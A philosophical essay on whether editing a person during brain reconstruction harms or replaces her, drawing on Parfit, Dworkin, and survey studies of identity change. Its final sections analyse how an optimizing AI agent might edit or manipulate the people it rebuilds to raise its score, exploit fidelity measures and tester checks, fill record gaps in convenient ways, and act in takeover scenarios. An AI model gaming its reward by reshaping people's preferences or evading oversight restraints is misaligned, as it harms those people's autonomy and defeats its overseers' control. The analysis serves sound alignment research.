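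On the degree view, the truth could lie between the last two columns. If the edited woman is Ruth to degree *d*, Ruth receives 70*d*, which is more than the 60 from a faithful rebuild only if *d* is above about 0.86. At 0.9 she gains 3 units, and at 0.8 she loses 4. We then don't have to decide whether Ruth lived or died, but the dilemma remains, because part of Ruth is gone and the operator changed the rest without permission. A large enough gain would still outweigh almost any loss of Ruth, as it did for Jenny and her happier backup. The operator ought to have asked Ruth, however much of her was going to remain.

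Some philosophers think an act can harm a person even if it leaves her better off. Seana Shiffrin imagined a rich man who cannot contact the people on a nearby island, so he drops gold on them from a plane. One piece breaks an islander's arm. The gold benefits the islander far more than the injury harms him, but Shiffrin thinks he can still complain. In her view, we may sometimes injure people without their consent to save them from something worse, but not just to give them an extra benefit.

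Ruth's edit could be either a treatment or an unneeded benefit. If sleeplessness was making her ill, the operator was treating her, and any vigilance she lost was like a scar from an operation. If she was coping well enough and he just preferred cheerful people, any vigilance she lost was like an injury from gold dropped on her as a gift.

### If the edited woman is someone new

An edit so thorough that it produces a different person raises Parfit's non-identity problem. He imagined a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child and, because she is so young, gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that one a better start. Waiting would not have made the first child better off, because he would never have existed. If his life is worth living, her decision did not make him worse off, yet there still seems to be something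 wrong with it.

A woman whom the operator created by rewriting Ruth is in the same position. She could complain about a separate mistake, such as migraines that a more careful operator would have spared her. She can't say that the rewriting made her worse off, because without it the operator would have built Ruth or nobody. Ruth has lost the life she would have had as a faithful reconstruction only if the operator would otherwise have built one. If he wouldn't have, then on the comparative account the rewriting left nobody worse off. It is hard to accept that an operator who slightly spoiled Ruth in rebuilding her would have harmed her by the standard of a faithful rebuild, while one who replaced her entirely might have harmed no one.

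Parfit suggested judging such choices without looking for a victim. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. This principle explains what is wrong with building a stranger who will have 30 units of well-being instead of Ruth, who would have 60. But it also implies that a stranger with 70 is a better result than Ruth with 60. Its supporters can reply that Parfit meant it for decisions about whom to bring into existence, and that Ruth has already lived and has claims that a merely possible stranger lacks. However, the principle doesn't specify those claims.

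The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gives one reason to prefer Ruth. He argued that we have a reason to keep a particular valuable thing that already exists, even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. For example, he would have been sorry to lose his old, worn eraser, although a new one would have worked just as well. He thought that someone who would swap any valuable thing for a slightly more valuable one cares about the amount of value in the world and not about the things that have it. On this view, building a stranger because she would be 10 units happier treats Ruth as a container for well-being. Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement could justify a replacement.

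His argument is weaker against the original edit, which was small. People who cherish an old clock still have it repaired. Ruth's brother could likewise want Ruth and no substitute, and still be very glad that she now sleeps.

People may also object to a calmer Ruth just because they are used to the anxious one. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to check for this, and Kevin Tobia quotes it in *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*. If someone thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction, we should ask about changing it in the other. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level cannot be improved on. Otherwise we may suspect them of status quo bias.

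Most people would be appalled if the operator had made Ruth more anxious. Anyone who also thinks it was bad for her to become less anxious has to explain why her genes and upbringing left her at the best level. One possible explanation is that Ruth had arranged her life around her worrying, and it may have made her careful with money and attentive to her brother. But it would be a coincidence if her level of anxiety was exactly right.

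The test doesn't answer the complaint that Ruth should have decided for herself. Someone can think a slightly calmer life would have been better for her and still object to the operator imposing it, just as we can object to a stranger repainting our house in a nicer colour.

### When the edit produces the approval

The operator can answer critics by pointing out that the woman says she is glad and would not go back, but she may be glad only because of the edit. If an operator can turn down anxiety, he can presumably also turn down resentment at being altered, so even a terrible edit could leave the patient grateful.

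Small edits could add up to a large change even if the person approves each one. Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* imagines someone who dislikes the idea of being blissfully satisfied all the time. On a bad day, she modifies her brain to feel a little better. Permanent bliss then seems less unappealing, so she modifies it a little more. She approves of every step when she takes it, but she might end up in a condition that would have horrified her at the start. She at least chose each change herself. If an operator made the changes for her and asked each new version to approve the next, he could collect many consents without ever asking the original person whether she wanted the end result.

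Ruth's approval of the edit should count for something. People who recover from severe depression are usually glad they did, even though the treatment is what made them able to be glad. It seems fair to weigh her approval by the reasons she gives. If the new Ruth says that she always wanted to sleep and now she can, she is judging the edit by a standard that the earlier Ruth shared. If she says that she no longer sees why she rang her brother every night, the edit may have changed the standard too. This is only a guide, because the earlier Ruth could have been mistaken, as anxious people sometimes are when they believe that their worrying keeps their families safe.

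A faithful reconstruction might be just as biased in the other direction. She could say she would hate to become so carefree, and that her worrying shows how much she loves people. Her refusal would come from the anxiety the operator wants to reduce, so neither woman is a neutral judge. Still, the anxious woman's attitudes come from Ruth's life, while some of the calm woman's come from the operator.

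Doctors and families meet a version of this conflict in dementia. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a visiting medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. She liked reading mysteries, although she jumped from page to page, and she painted much the same picture over and over. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get once she had dementia. He argued that doctors should follow it. In his view, people care about pleasant experiences but also have convictions about what makes their lives good as a whole, and those convictions still count when they can no longer remember or understand them.

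The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed. She doubted that most people have such definite views about the shape of their lives, and pointed out that people who sign these documents may know very little about what dementia would be like for them. Above all, the woman the doctors have to treat is enjoying her life, and would lose it because of a preference she no longer has.

Some philosophers go further and suggest that such a directive lapses because the patient has become a different person from the one who signed it. One objection, raised in a *Neuroethics* symposium on Tobia's paper, is that directives which lapse once people are "no longer themselves" would never apply at all. This is perhaps too strong, since people also sign directives about comas and other conditions that may not change their character. But the objection does apply to Margo, because her directive was written for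 the kind of change that supposedly cancels it.

Dworkin's argument becomes weaker and Dresser's stronger once the operator builds the edited person. While Ruth exists only as a scan, there is no contented woman whose happiness could outweigh Ruth's earlier wishes, so respecting them harms nobody. Once the calm woman is alive, making her anxious again would hurt someone who would beg the operator not to do it. An operator could exploit this by editing first and then appealing to the wishes of the woman he has made. So an edit may have been wrong to make even if reversing it would be cruel.

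### Becoming an ideal self, or losing oneself

The edit looks different if Ruth had spent years in therapy trying to become calmer. Max More, in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3*, asks why we should value remaining unchanged at all. He agrees with Parfit about what personal identity consists in, but denies that we have to care less about our future selves whenever we have fewer connections to them. He thinks a loss of connectedness may matter less if it brings us closer to our "ideal selves", and that our plans and principles can keep us caring about our future even if we will be very different.

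The philosopher David DeGrazia reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to life stories. He argues that someone who takes an antidepressant to become more confident and outgoing may be creating herself, and that the new personality can be truly hers if she chose it in line with her values. Unlike More, DeGrazia thinks people are essentially organisms, so he would presumably say that Ruth died when the machine took her apart. But his argument about choice is still relevant to anyone who thinks she survived.

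Neither view does much to defend an operator who acted without asking. More's argument depends on Ruth's ideals, and the operator may have had only his own in mind. If he happened to give her the temperament she had been working towards, he did move her closer to her ideal self, but on DeGrazia's view she did not create that temperament. Ruth might be delighted to have it anyway, or she might regret not having achieved it herself.

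Other philosophers fear that enhancement could destroy the person it is meant to benefit. Nicholas Agar worries about radical enhancement, which would take people's abilities far beyond anything human. If an operator made Ruth a thousand times more intelligent, her old friendships and ambitions might seem to her the way a toddler's games seem to an adult, and she might have little reason to continue any of them. Susan Schneider has argued that someone who buys enough enhancements may not survive to enjoy them, and that we don't know where the limit is. No single purchase looks fatal, so the buyer faces the same difficulty as the patient in Parfit's spectra.

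These two pairs of philosophers disagree less than they seem to, because More's and DeGrazia's arguments are most convincing for gradual changes that people choose, and Agar's and Schneider's for enormous ones. Lowering Ruth's anxiety is well within the human range. They really conflict over someone whose ideal is itself inhuman, such as a man who longs to become a vast intelligence. More's reasoning suggests that each step could express what he most wants. Agar could reply that the being at the end would no longer care about what the man wanted. The man's ideals would then have produced a being that didn't share them, which is hardly a good way for him to continue.

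Moderate changes can also be hard to judge. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver electrical pulses to the brain. *Becoming more oneself?* reports a study in which researchers asked patients treated this way for obsessive-compulsive disorder whether they had changed as a person. According to the paper, earlier accounts of personality and identity don't adequately explain how to tell whether a patient has become more herself or less. Patients can at least compare their lives before and after treatment, while an operator looking at a scan has to guess whether Ruth's anxiety hides the real Ruth or is part of her.

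### Experiments on improvement and decline

Ordinary people's answer seems to depend partly on whether they think the change is good. The surveys in which moral traits mattered so much were mostly about loss. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) examined what people would say if Gage had improved. He gave 140 people one of two stories. In one, the accident made an extremely kind Phineas extremely cruel, and in the other it made an extremely cruel Phineas kind. Participants then read about two characters, Art, who thought Phineas had changed but was still the same person, and Bart, who thought Phineas had died and a different person now existed.

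Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Art) to 7 (strong agreement with Bart). The average was 2.61 when Phineas became kind and 3.26 when he became cruel. The difference is modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and both averages are on Art's side of the midpoint. Tobia found a similar gap with another 140 people in a study based on Parfit's story of the young Russian. Participants were more inclined to say that the Russian was still the same person, and could release his wife from her promise, if he first opposed giving land to the peasants and later supported it (2.85, compared with 3.63 in the original story).

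Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, repeated the Gage experiment and got almost the same result, with averages of 2.65 for improvement and 3.32 for decline. They also asked how many people the story described, not counting Art, Bart and the doctors. After they excluded 33 participants who answered three or more, 93% of those who read about the improvement and 92% of those who read about the decline counted only one person. So hardly any of these participants believed that one man had literally been replaced by another, whatever they meant by agreeing with Bart.

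In *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, Earp, Skorburg and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect in addiction and recovery, a more ordinary kind of change. In their first study, people rated a man called Jim as more changed when he became addicted to drugs (74 out of 100) than when he recovered (65). When they repeated the study with more people, the gap shrank to less than 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. But the stories hadn't said whether Jim changed morally. When the researchers made the moral change explicit in a preregistered study with five different characters and 1,178 participants, the gap was 8 or 9 points, whether the drug was a medicine or a recreational one.

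Their last study, with 636 participants, comes closest to Ruth's case. Jim took a medicine that made him a better or a worse person, and he had wanted beforehand either to be good or to be a "bad boy". People rated him as about equally changed by an improvement he had wanted (76.0) and one he had not (76.6), but as less changed by a turn for the worse he had wanted (75.5) than by one he had not (83.0). His wishes affected ratings of how far he had moved from his true self whether he became better or worse. People apparently don't think an unwanted improvement changes who someone is more than a wanted one does, although they do think it leaves him less true to himself.

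People judge themselves in a similar way. *Personal change and the continuity of the self* (Molouki and Bartels, 2017) reports a study in which 292 people imagined 40 of their own characteristics changing and rated each change from 0 ("really be myself") to 100 ("not at all be myself"). Improvements averaged 27, changes for the worse averaged 50, and changes with no stated direction averaged 44. The gap between improvement and worsening was widest for morality and personality.

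Expectations also mattered a great deal. In a second study, with 299 people, an improvement scored 19 if the participant expected the characteristic to improve, but 43 if she expected it to get worse, which was about as disruptive as an expected worsening (39). In a third study, a characteristic's staying the same scored 33 among people who wanted it to improve, while its improving scored 18 among people who wanted it to stay the same. By this measure, preserving a fault that Ruth was desperate to lose might leave her feeling less herself than removing it would. But the participants were imagining changes that they considered improvements, and Ruth might not have agreed with the operator that calm was one.

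### Insight or bias?

Tobia leaves open whether the direction of a change matters to identity. If it doesn't, these judgments are partly mistaken, and philosophers should be warier of using stories like Gage's as evidence. If it does, whether someone is the same person depends partly on whether he has become better or worse.

As a claim about numerical identity, the second conclusion leads to odd results. One of Tobia's examples is the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes Charlie, a man with an intellectual disability, brilliant until he declines again. Readers tend to accept that the brilliant man is still Charlie, but one critic describes the decline as a "moment of death". If improvement preserved identity and decline broke it, the last Charlie would be a different person from the first, although they are much more like each other than either is like the genius. In the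 reverse case, a son who became addicted and then recovered would be the same person as the addict but not as the boy his parents knew before, although his parents would surely say that they had got him back.

What counts as an improvement also depends on who is judging. In a replication with 803 Americans, *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman confirmed that people see morally good changes as truer to someone's real self than bad ones, and that they are more likely to see a change as revealing the true self when it fits their own political views. If a man becomes more conservative, conservatives and liberals may therefore disagree about whether he has found or lost himself. They can't both be detecting a fact about him, and a simpler explanation is that each side is reporting which version of him it prefers.

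Collier takes this kind of suspicion much further in *Natural belief in persistent selves*, arguing, like the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, that the ordinary belief in a lasting core self comes from psychological bias rather than evidence. If he is right, people are wrong to see improvement as the emergence of a true self, or to think that Ruth's anxiety was part of an unchanging core that the operator damaged.

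These judgments may still offer some insight if they are about something other than survival. Urminsky and Bartels suggest that people often have in mind what they call personal continuity, which is distinct from both numerical identity and mere similarity. A person's idea of herself may include where she is heading as well as what she is like now. That would fit the results about expectations and wishes, and it is close to what More and DeGrazia say about ideals and life stories. On this interpretation, an improvement preserves continuity when it takes someone further in a direction she was already heading. An improvement in a direction she neither wanted nor expected doesn't preserve continuity just because other people admire the result.

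An operator's opinion is therefore poor evidence of how much he has changed Ruth. He chose the edit because he thought it was good, so he is likely to underestimate the difference it made, or to believe he has brought out the real Ruth. People who prefer the new Ruth may make the same mistake.

The bias could also affect what the builders let the new Ruth do. In another experiment, Tobia described John, who had given researchers his brain scans and personal memories on the condition that only he could have them destroyed. After brain surgery changed his character, the man who woke up asked them to destroy everything. People were more willing, by about half a standard deviation, to say that he was still John and could have it destroyed if he had changed from cruel to kind than from kind to cruel. If the new Ruth asked the builders to delete the unedited scan, they might likewise agree because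 they found her much pleasanter than the old one. That would be a bad reason, because building the earlier Ruth from that scan is the only way left to ask her whether she wanted the edit.

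## Why might an optimizing agent change the people it rebuilds?

The operator who calmed Ruth made a choice about one person. If an AI system did the rebuilding, whatever led it to change one person could lead it to change everyone it rebuilt.

An optimizing agent picks whichever action it expects to score highest by some measure. Suppose someone puts such an agent in charge of reconstructions, and its score depends on how happy, satisfied or approving the rebuilt people are. It can raise the score by improving the world they wake up in, or by rebuilding them to be easier to please.

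While Ruth is alive, the second method is slow. Therapy might take years to calm her, and she can refuse it, so an agent might do better to pay her bills. During a reconstruction, though, Ruth isn't awake to refuse, and the agent has to set the strength of every connection in her brain anyway. If it knows which connections make her anxious, it can choose different values for them with almost no extra work, while paying her bills would cost as much as before.

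Nobody knows how to find those connections today, and no AI system has rebuilt anyone. The argument is about what an agent would have reason to do if it could.

### Four routes to an edit

Some edits would be repairs. Suppose Victor has a brain tumour when the machine scans him. A faithful reconstruction would also have the tumour and would soon die of it. An agent that valued Victor's welfare would leave the tumour out.

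An agent might also change what people want. Suppose Ruth longs to live by the sea, and the agent loses points for each of her unfulfilled wishes. It can avoid losing points by finding her a house on the coast or by rebuilding her without the longing, though the second option gives her nothing by the earlier Ruth's standards.

Limited storage could lead an agent to edit people even if it had no interest in anyone's mood. At 10¹⁵ bits per brain, roughly the figure that synapse measurements suggest, records of eight billion people would fill 10²⁴ bytes, or one yottabyte. An agent could save space by storing one standard brain and recording only how each person differs from it. Unusual people would then take up the most space, so reducing their peculiarities would save the most.

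Finally, an agent might change people when it fills gaps in their records. Suppose Ruth's scan is equally consistent with mild and severe anxiety. The agent has to choose one, and it picks mild anxiety because that scores better. Filling gaps with average values would make a very cheerful man gloomier, but filling them with whatever scores best would push everyone in the same direction. This bias would be hard to detect in Ruth alone, because her record doesn't show how severe her anxiety was. But testers could hide known details of many people and check whether the agent's guesses erred mostly in the pleasant direction.

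*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary company that builds Emma, an emulation of a human brain, from scans of thousands of volunteers. Many of her initial settings are averages across the volunteers, and at first she barely functions. The company adjusts her by trial and error until she can think coherently, and modifies her goals as one of its safety measures. Bradley and Saad argue that treating her in these ways could seriously wrong her. Emma is not a reconstruction of any one person, but builders who adjusted an average brain until it worked could easily adjust Ruth until she cooperated.

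### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers shows how an agent might weigh the gains from editing against the loss of the original. Let *e* be the share of Ruth that the agent edits, from 0 to 1. The reconstruction's welfare is 10 + 40*e*, and the degree to which she is Ruth is 1 − *e*.

Suppose the agent multiplies welfare by the degree of survival, as Freddie the miner did with his payoffs. It then maximizes

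(10 + 40*e*)(1 − *e*) = 10 + 30*e* − 40*e*²

The slope of this curve is 30 − 80*e*, which is zero when *e* = 0.375, so the agent edits 37.5% of Ruth. The result has a welfare of 25 and is 0.625 Ruth, which gives a score of about 15.6. Leaving her unedited would score 10.

A designer alarmed by such edits might tell the agent to maximize welfare but keep at least half of the original person. Every extra edit adds welfare, so the agent edits exactly 50%, and the worst result the designer would accept becomes the standard one.

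| Rule | Share edited | Welfare | Degree to which she is Ruth | Welfare × degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unrequested edits | 0% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Maximize welfare × degree | 37.5% | 25 | 0.625 | 15.6 |
| Maximize welfare, keep at least half | 50% | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Maximize welfare, no limit | 100% | 50 | 0 | 0 |

An agent would presumably make the most useful edits first, so it is unrealistic to assume that every edit helps equally. If welfare were 10 + 40√*e* instead, earlier edits would help more than later ones. The agent that multiplies welfare by the degree of survival would then stop at 25%. The agent with the limit would still edit 50%, because every edit up to the limit adds some welfare.

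A stricter limit would reduce how much the agent edits but not control what it edits. If it had to preserve 90% of Ruth, it would use the remaining 10% for the edits that raised its score most, which might be to her grief for her parents or her habit of complaining. It would also exploit any weakness in the fidelity measure. If memory had four-fifths of the weight and moral character one-fifth, the agent could replace Ruth's entire moral character and still report 80% fidelity.

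Multiplying by the degree of survival also makes the agent edit the unhappiest people most, which its designers might not expect. If a person's unedited welfare is *a* instead of 10, the best share to edit is ½ − *a*/80. Someone who starts at 40 or above keeps everything, while someone who starts at 2 loses 47.5%. That may be reasonable when the unhappiness comes from pain, but it is disturbing when it comes from grief or from disliking life under the agent's control.

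A rule against unrequested edits sets *e* = 0 for everyone, regardless of the numbers. It forgoes all the gains, including the removal of Victor's tumour. An agent could also evade the rule by persuading people to request edits, or by choosing convenient infill and denying that this counted as editing.

### Delighted users and stored scans

Writers on AI have long worried about goals like these. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a powerful AI might achieve its goal in a way its makers never intended. For example, an AI asked to make people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

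According to a review on Astral Codex Ten, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a chatbot called Mink in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its makers trained it to keep users engaged. In the simplest version of the scenario, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts humans in cages and forces them to express constant delight at its conversation. In a slightly more complicated version, it prefers artificial partners, so it kills all the humans and talks to AIs it has designed to be perfectly delighted.

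Mink replaces people rather than editing them. So does the AI in a parable by Soares, which appears in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That AI fills galaxies with vaguely human-shaped puppets that satisfy drives it picked up in training. An agent that wants only delighted company has no reason to start from Ruth, because it can design someone more suitable from scratch. It would edit Ruth only if its goal required Ruth, or at least someone who counted as her. How much it could change would then depend on its definition of who counts as Ruth.

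In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that wants to preserve humanity with people who want to preserve nature. Even keen conservationists might remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony if they could, because they want other things besides preservation. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, an AI that wanted to keep humans would probably have "some edits it wants to make to those humans". One of their examples is an AI that digitizes everyone's brain and leaves the results in a simulated environment. They stress that these are examples, not predictions, and that they don't really expect an AI to preserve humans at all.

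The comparison gives some reason to expect edits, since people as they are would rarely be the best fit for all of an agent's many goals. It gives little indication of how large the edits would be. *But why would the AI kill us?* notes that there are still plenty of horses, although most are no longer economically useful, because some people like having them around. Those people have also bred horses to be calm and easy to ride, but they have left much of the horse unchanged. An agent that liked humans might likewise leave much of a person unchanged.

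In online forums, people who argue about whether an AI takeover would kill everyone mean different things when they say that an AI might be slightly kind. Some mean that it might save human brain states on a drive, perhaps to trade with aliens. Others mean that the survivors would still live fairly normal lives, but under surveillance. Most people would presumably find the first outcome much more frightening.

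One argument for the second outcome is that an agent with a galaxy's resources would need almost none of them to keep people alive. If it valued humans enough to save their scans, it should value them enough to leave them alone, especially as they would strongly prefer that. One participant estimated that a space station with an apartment for everybody would take about a thousand cubic kilometres of material, or a billionth of the Earth's volume. The usual reply is that a powerful agent could find other uses for that material, and might think it lost nothing by killing people and storing enough data to recreate them later. But scanning billions of brains would take a lot of resources for an AI that had only just taken over, so it might leave people alive at first.

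Neither side can show how much an unknown agent would value living people. But the outcome matters for editing, because people who exist only as records can't resist being changed. The agent can decide years later whether to rebuild them and which version to build.

### Research on AI systems that influence preferences

The formal research is about living users, not stored ones. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that a system designed to do what people intend will tend to change their intentions, even if it never seeks power or malfunctions. In the paper's simulations, an AI could drastically change people's goals and values although its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. The paper suggests fixed limits on how far an AI may influence values, but an optimizing agent might influence them as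 much as the limits allow, as it did in the example above.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. In the standard model of a learning agent, a fixed reward function scores each action *a* taken in a state of the world *s*. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ, and the same event can get a different score once θ has changed. If the person scores each moment as she experiences it, the agent maximizes

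*U* = Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ)

where *t* counts the steps in time. This seems reasonable, but it rewards the agent for moving θ to a value that gives high scores.

In one example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories that turn him into a believer. Bob hates the idea at first, so the first exposure scores −100. After that he loves it, and each further exposure scores 100. The agent breaks even after two steps and is ahead after three, so if it plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

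An agent rebuilding Bob from a scan could do even better by building him as a believer, so that the Bob who would have given the first −100 never woke up. The edit would benefit the agent from the first step. One proposed remedy, making agents plan only a short way ahead, wouldn't help here, because it works by leaving the agent too little time to make up the initial loss. Short planning isn't reliable with living people either. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender system that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later.

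"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either rewards undesirable influence or is so cautious that the agent may do nothing useful. One objective judges outcomes by the preferences the person would have developed without the AI. That would be difficult to apply to Ruth, because a stored scan doesn't develop.

The most cautious objective lets the agent act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences she could come to have. This seems to protect both the anxious Ruth and the calm one. But an agent that can build any mind could produce a Ruth who would object to almost anything, including the removal of a tumour. If the agent had to satisfy every possible Ruth, it might never be able to depart from inaction. Its designers would still have to decide whether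 inaction meant building her faithfully or leaving her in storage.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also think this objective is too conservative. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should limit the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. In their sketch, a system maximizes an estimate of well-being under constraints. One constraint limits the conflict among a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. Another limits how dissatisfied she would be with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she has at the end.

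These constraints are sensible for someone using a chatbot, but an agent that could edit people might satisfy them too easily. It could end the conflict between Ruth's love of cake and her wish to be healthy by deleting either one. It could also give her final preferences that led her to approve of everything it had done. Each constraint also has a tolerance, and the agent could use all of it. Kanwal and Tran want further protection against manipulation and false beliefs. That might rule out the worst edits, but it is unclear what it means to manipulate someone before she exists.

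### What current systems do

Chatbots already flatter people. According to Carroll and colleagues, training on human ratings can be expected to produce this, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. A system can earn a better rating by improving the answer, but also by sounding authoritative or hiding a weakness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that AI systems can manipulate people with guilt, fear of missing out and appeals for sympathy. It measures manipulation by changes in users' beliefs.

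Flattery of this kind influences someone's opinion of an answer, which is much less than altering her lasting preferences. There is better evidence that software can influence mood and opinion on a large scale. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their feeds, and the users' own posts became measurably more positive or negative. But researchers designed that change, so the experiment does not show that an optimizing system would change people because this made them easier to satisfy.

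*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested for an incentive more directly, using preference models, which developers use to score possible answers while training a chatbot. The researchers generated several answers at a time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected the one that a preference model scored highest. The more answers they generated, the more strongly the selection reflected what the preference model rewarded. A standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, sometimes scored an answer highest that could leave users less in charge of their own beliefs or decisions, even when a better one was available. But it did not strongly favour such answers, and the researchers note that their artificial prompts were not typical of real use.

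So the incentive exists in present systems, but it appears to be weak in at least one of them. Anything beyond that is conjecture. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want towards its own ends while seeming to serve them, but it has not measured this. The idea that a future agent would do the same to people it rebuilt requires several further assumptions, including that reconstruction is possible and that somebody gives the agent a score of this kind.

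### When leaving someone alone would be cruel

The case for allowing some edits is very strong. If the agent rebuilt Victor with his tumour, it would bring him back to die again. Someone scanned in the last days of an agonizing illness might wake up screaming. A rule that required the agent to reproduce these conditions would harm the person to keep the copy faithful to the record. Victor may have left no instructions, but his tumour, like a burst appendix, needs treatment before he can give any.

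It is hard to allow these repairs without allowing everything else an agent might call a repair. One possible standard is to restore people to how they were before they fell ill. But suppose Victor's tumour grew slowly for ten years and made him funnier and more impulsive, and he met his wife during that time. Removing its effects would bring back a man she had never met. The standard also can't help someone who has been in pain since birth, because she has no healthy earlier state to return to.

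The agent could instead compare people with a typical healthy human. This would help the woman who was born in pain, but it might treat any unusual trait as a fault. The American psychiatric diagnostic manual listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. An agent that had learned its idea of health from that manual would have changed many people who had nothing wrong with them.

Addiction is hard to classify by either standard. As Kanwal and Tran note, public health already treats the preferences behind smoking and drug use as legitimate targets for intervention. Few heroin addicts would object to waking up without the craving. But once an agent may correct wants that it considers distorted, it has a motive to judge any want distorted if it would take a lot of resources to satisfy.

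A narrower rule would allow only the edits a person needs in order to wake up and decide about the rest. The agent could remove Victor's tumour and reduce a patient's agony enough for her to think. It would have to leave Ruth's anxiety alone, because that can wait. The rule would sometimes be hard to apply, for instance to someone scanned during a psychotic episode, whose ability to decide is in doubt. It would still exclude most edits an agent would make for its own convenience.

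### How well would the proposed restraints work?

The obvious way to restrain such an agent is to require the original's consent before the scan. This protects people who know what they want and say so clearly, but people can be wrong about what they will want later. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. An agent that judged everything by his original wishes would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, however miserable he was. Broad consent is also dangerous, because someone who signed a form with the instruction "make me happy" would have agreed to almost any edit.

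Measuring fidelity from the original rather than the latest version stops an agent from turning Ruth into someone else through a series of small rebuilds. The agent could still make the full amount of change allowed at once, or make changes that the measure gives little weight. The designers could keep part of the measure secret, or have testers look for changes it doesn't detect. Either would make the measure harder to exploit, though a capable agent might work out what the testers usually check.

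Marking gaps works well for lost memories, because people can ask others about them. But an agent penalized for upsetting people would prefer to invent something pleasant. Marking is less useful for the strengths of individual connections, because the builders can't leave those blank and Ruth could hardly read a list of millions of guesses. It would be better to take the choice away from the agent, for example by having a separate program pick at random from the values the evidence allows. This would remove the systematic bias towards convenient people.

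If the builders keep the unedited record, others can discover an edit and perhaps reverse it. But somebody has to want to do this, and the edited Ruth may not. An agent that held the only copy could also alter it, or delete it to save space. An independent organisation could hold a second copy and check reconstructions against it, but it could then also build a Ruth of its own.

Asking the rebuilt person after the edit is the weakest of these restraints, because the edit itself may have produced the approval. Carroll and colleagues say that judging events by a person's final preferences gives an agent "carte blanche" for influence. Asking Ruth after she wakes but before any optional edit is much better, although the agent could still affect her answer by how it put the question. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive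 than when they hear how many die, even though the figures are equivalent. Someone whose score does not depend on Ruth's answer should therefore explain the options to her.

Combining the restraints would help, since an agent that got Ruth's approval by editing her would still have to explain a mismatch with a record it did not control. But all the restraints assume that the agent's makers can get it to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that present training methods could reliably make an AI obey if it were much more capable than its makers. If they are right, such an agent would follow the restraints only while doing so suited its goals.
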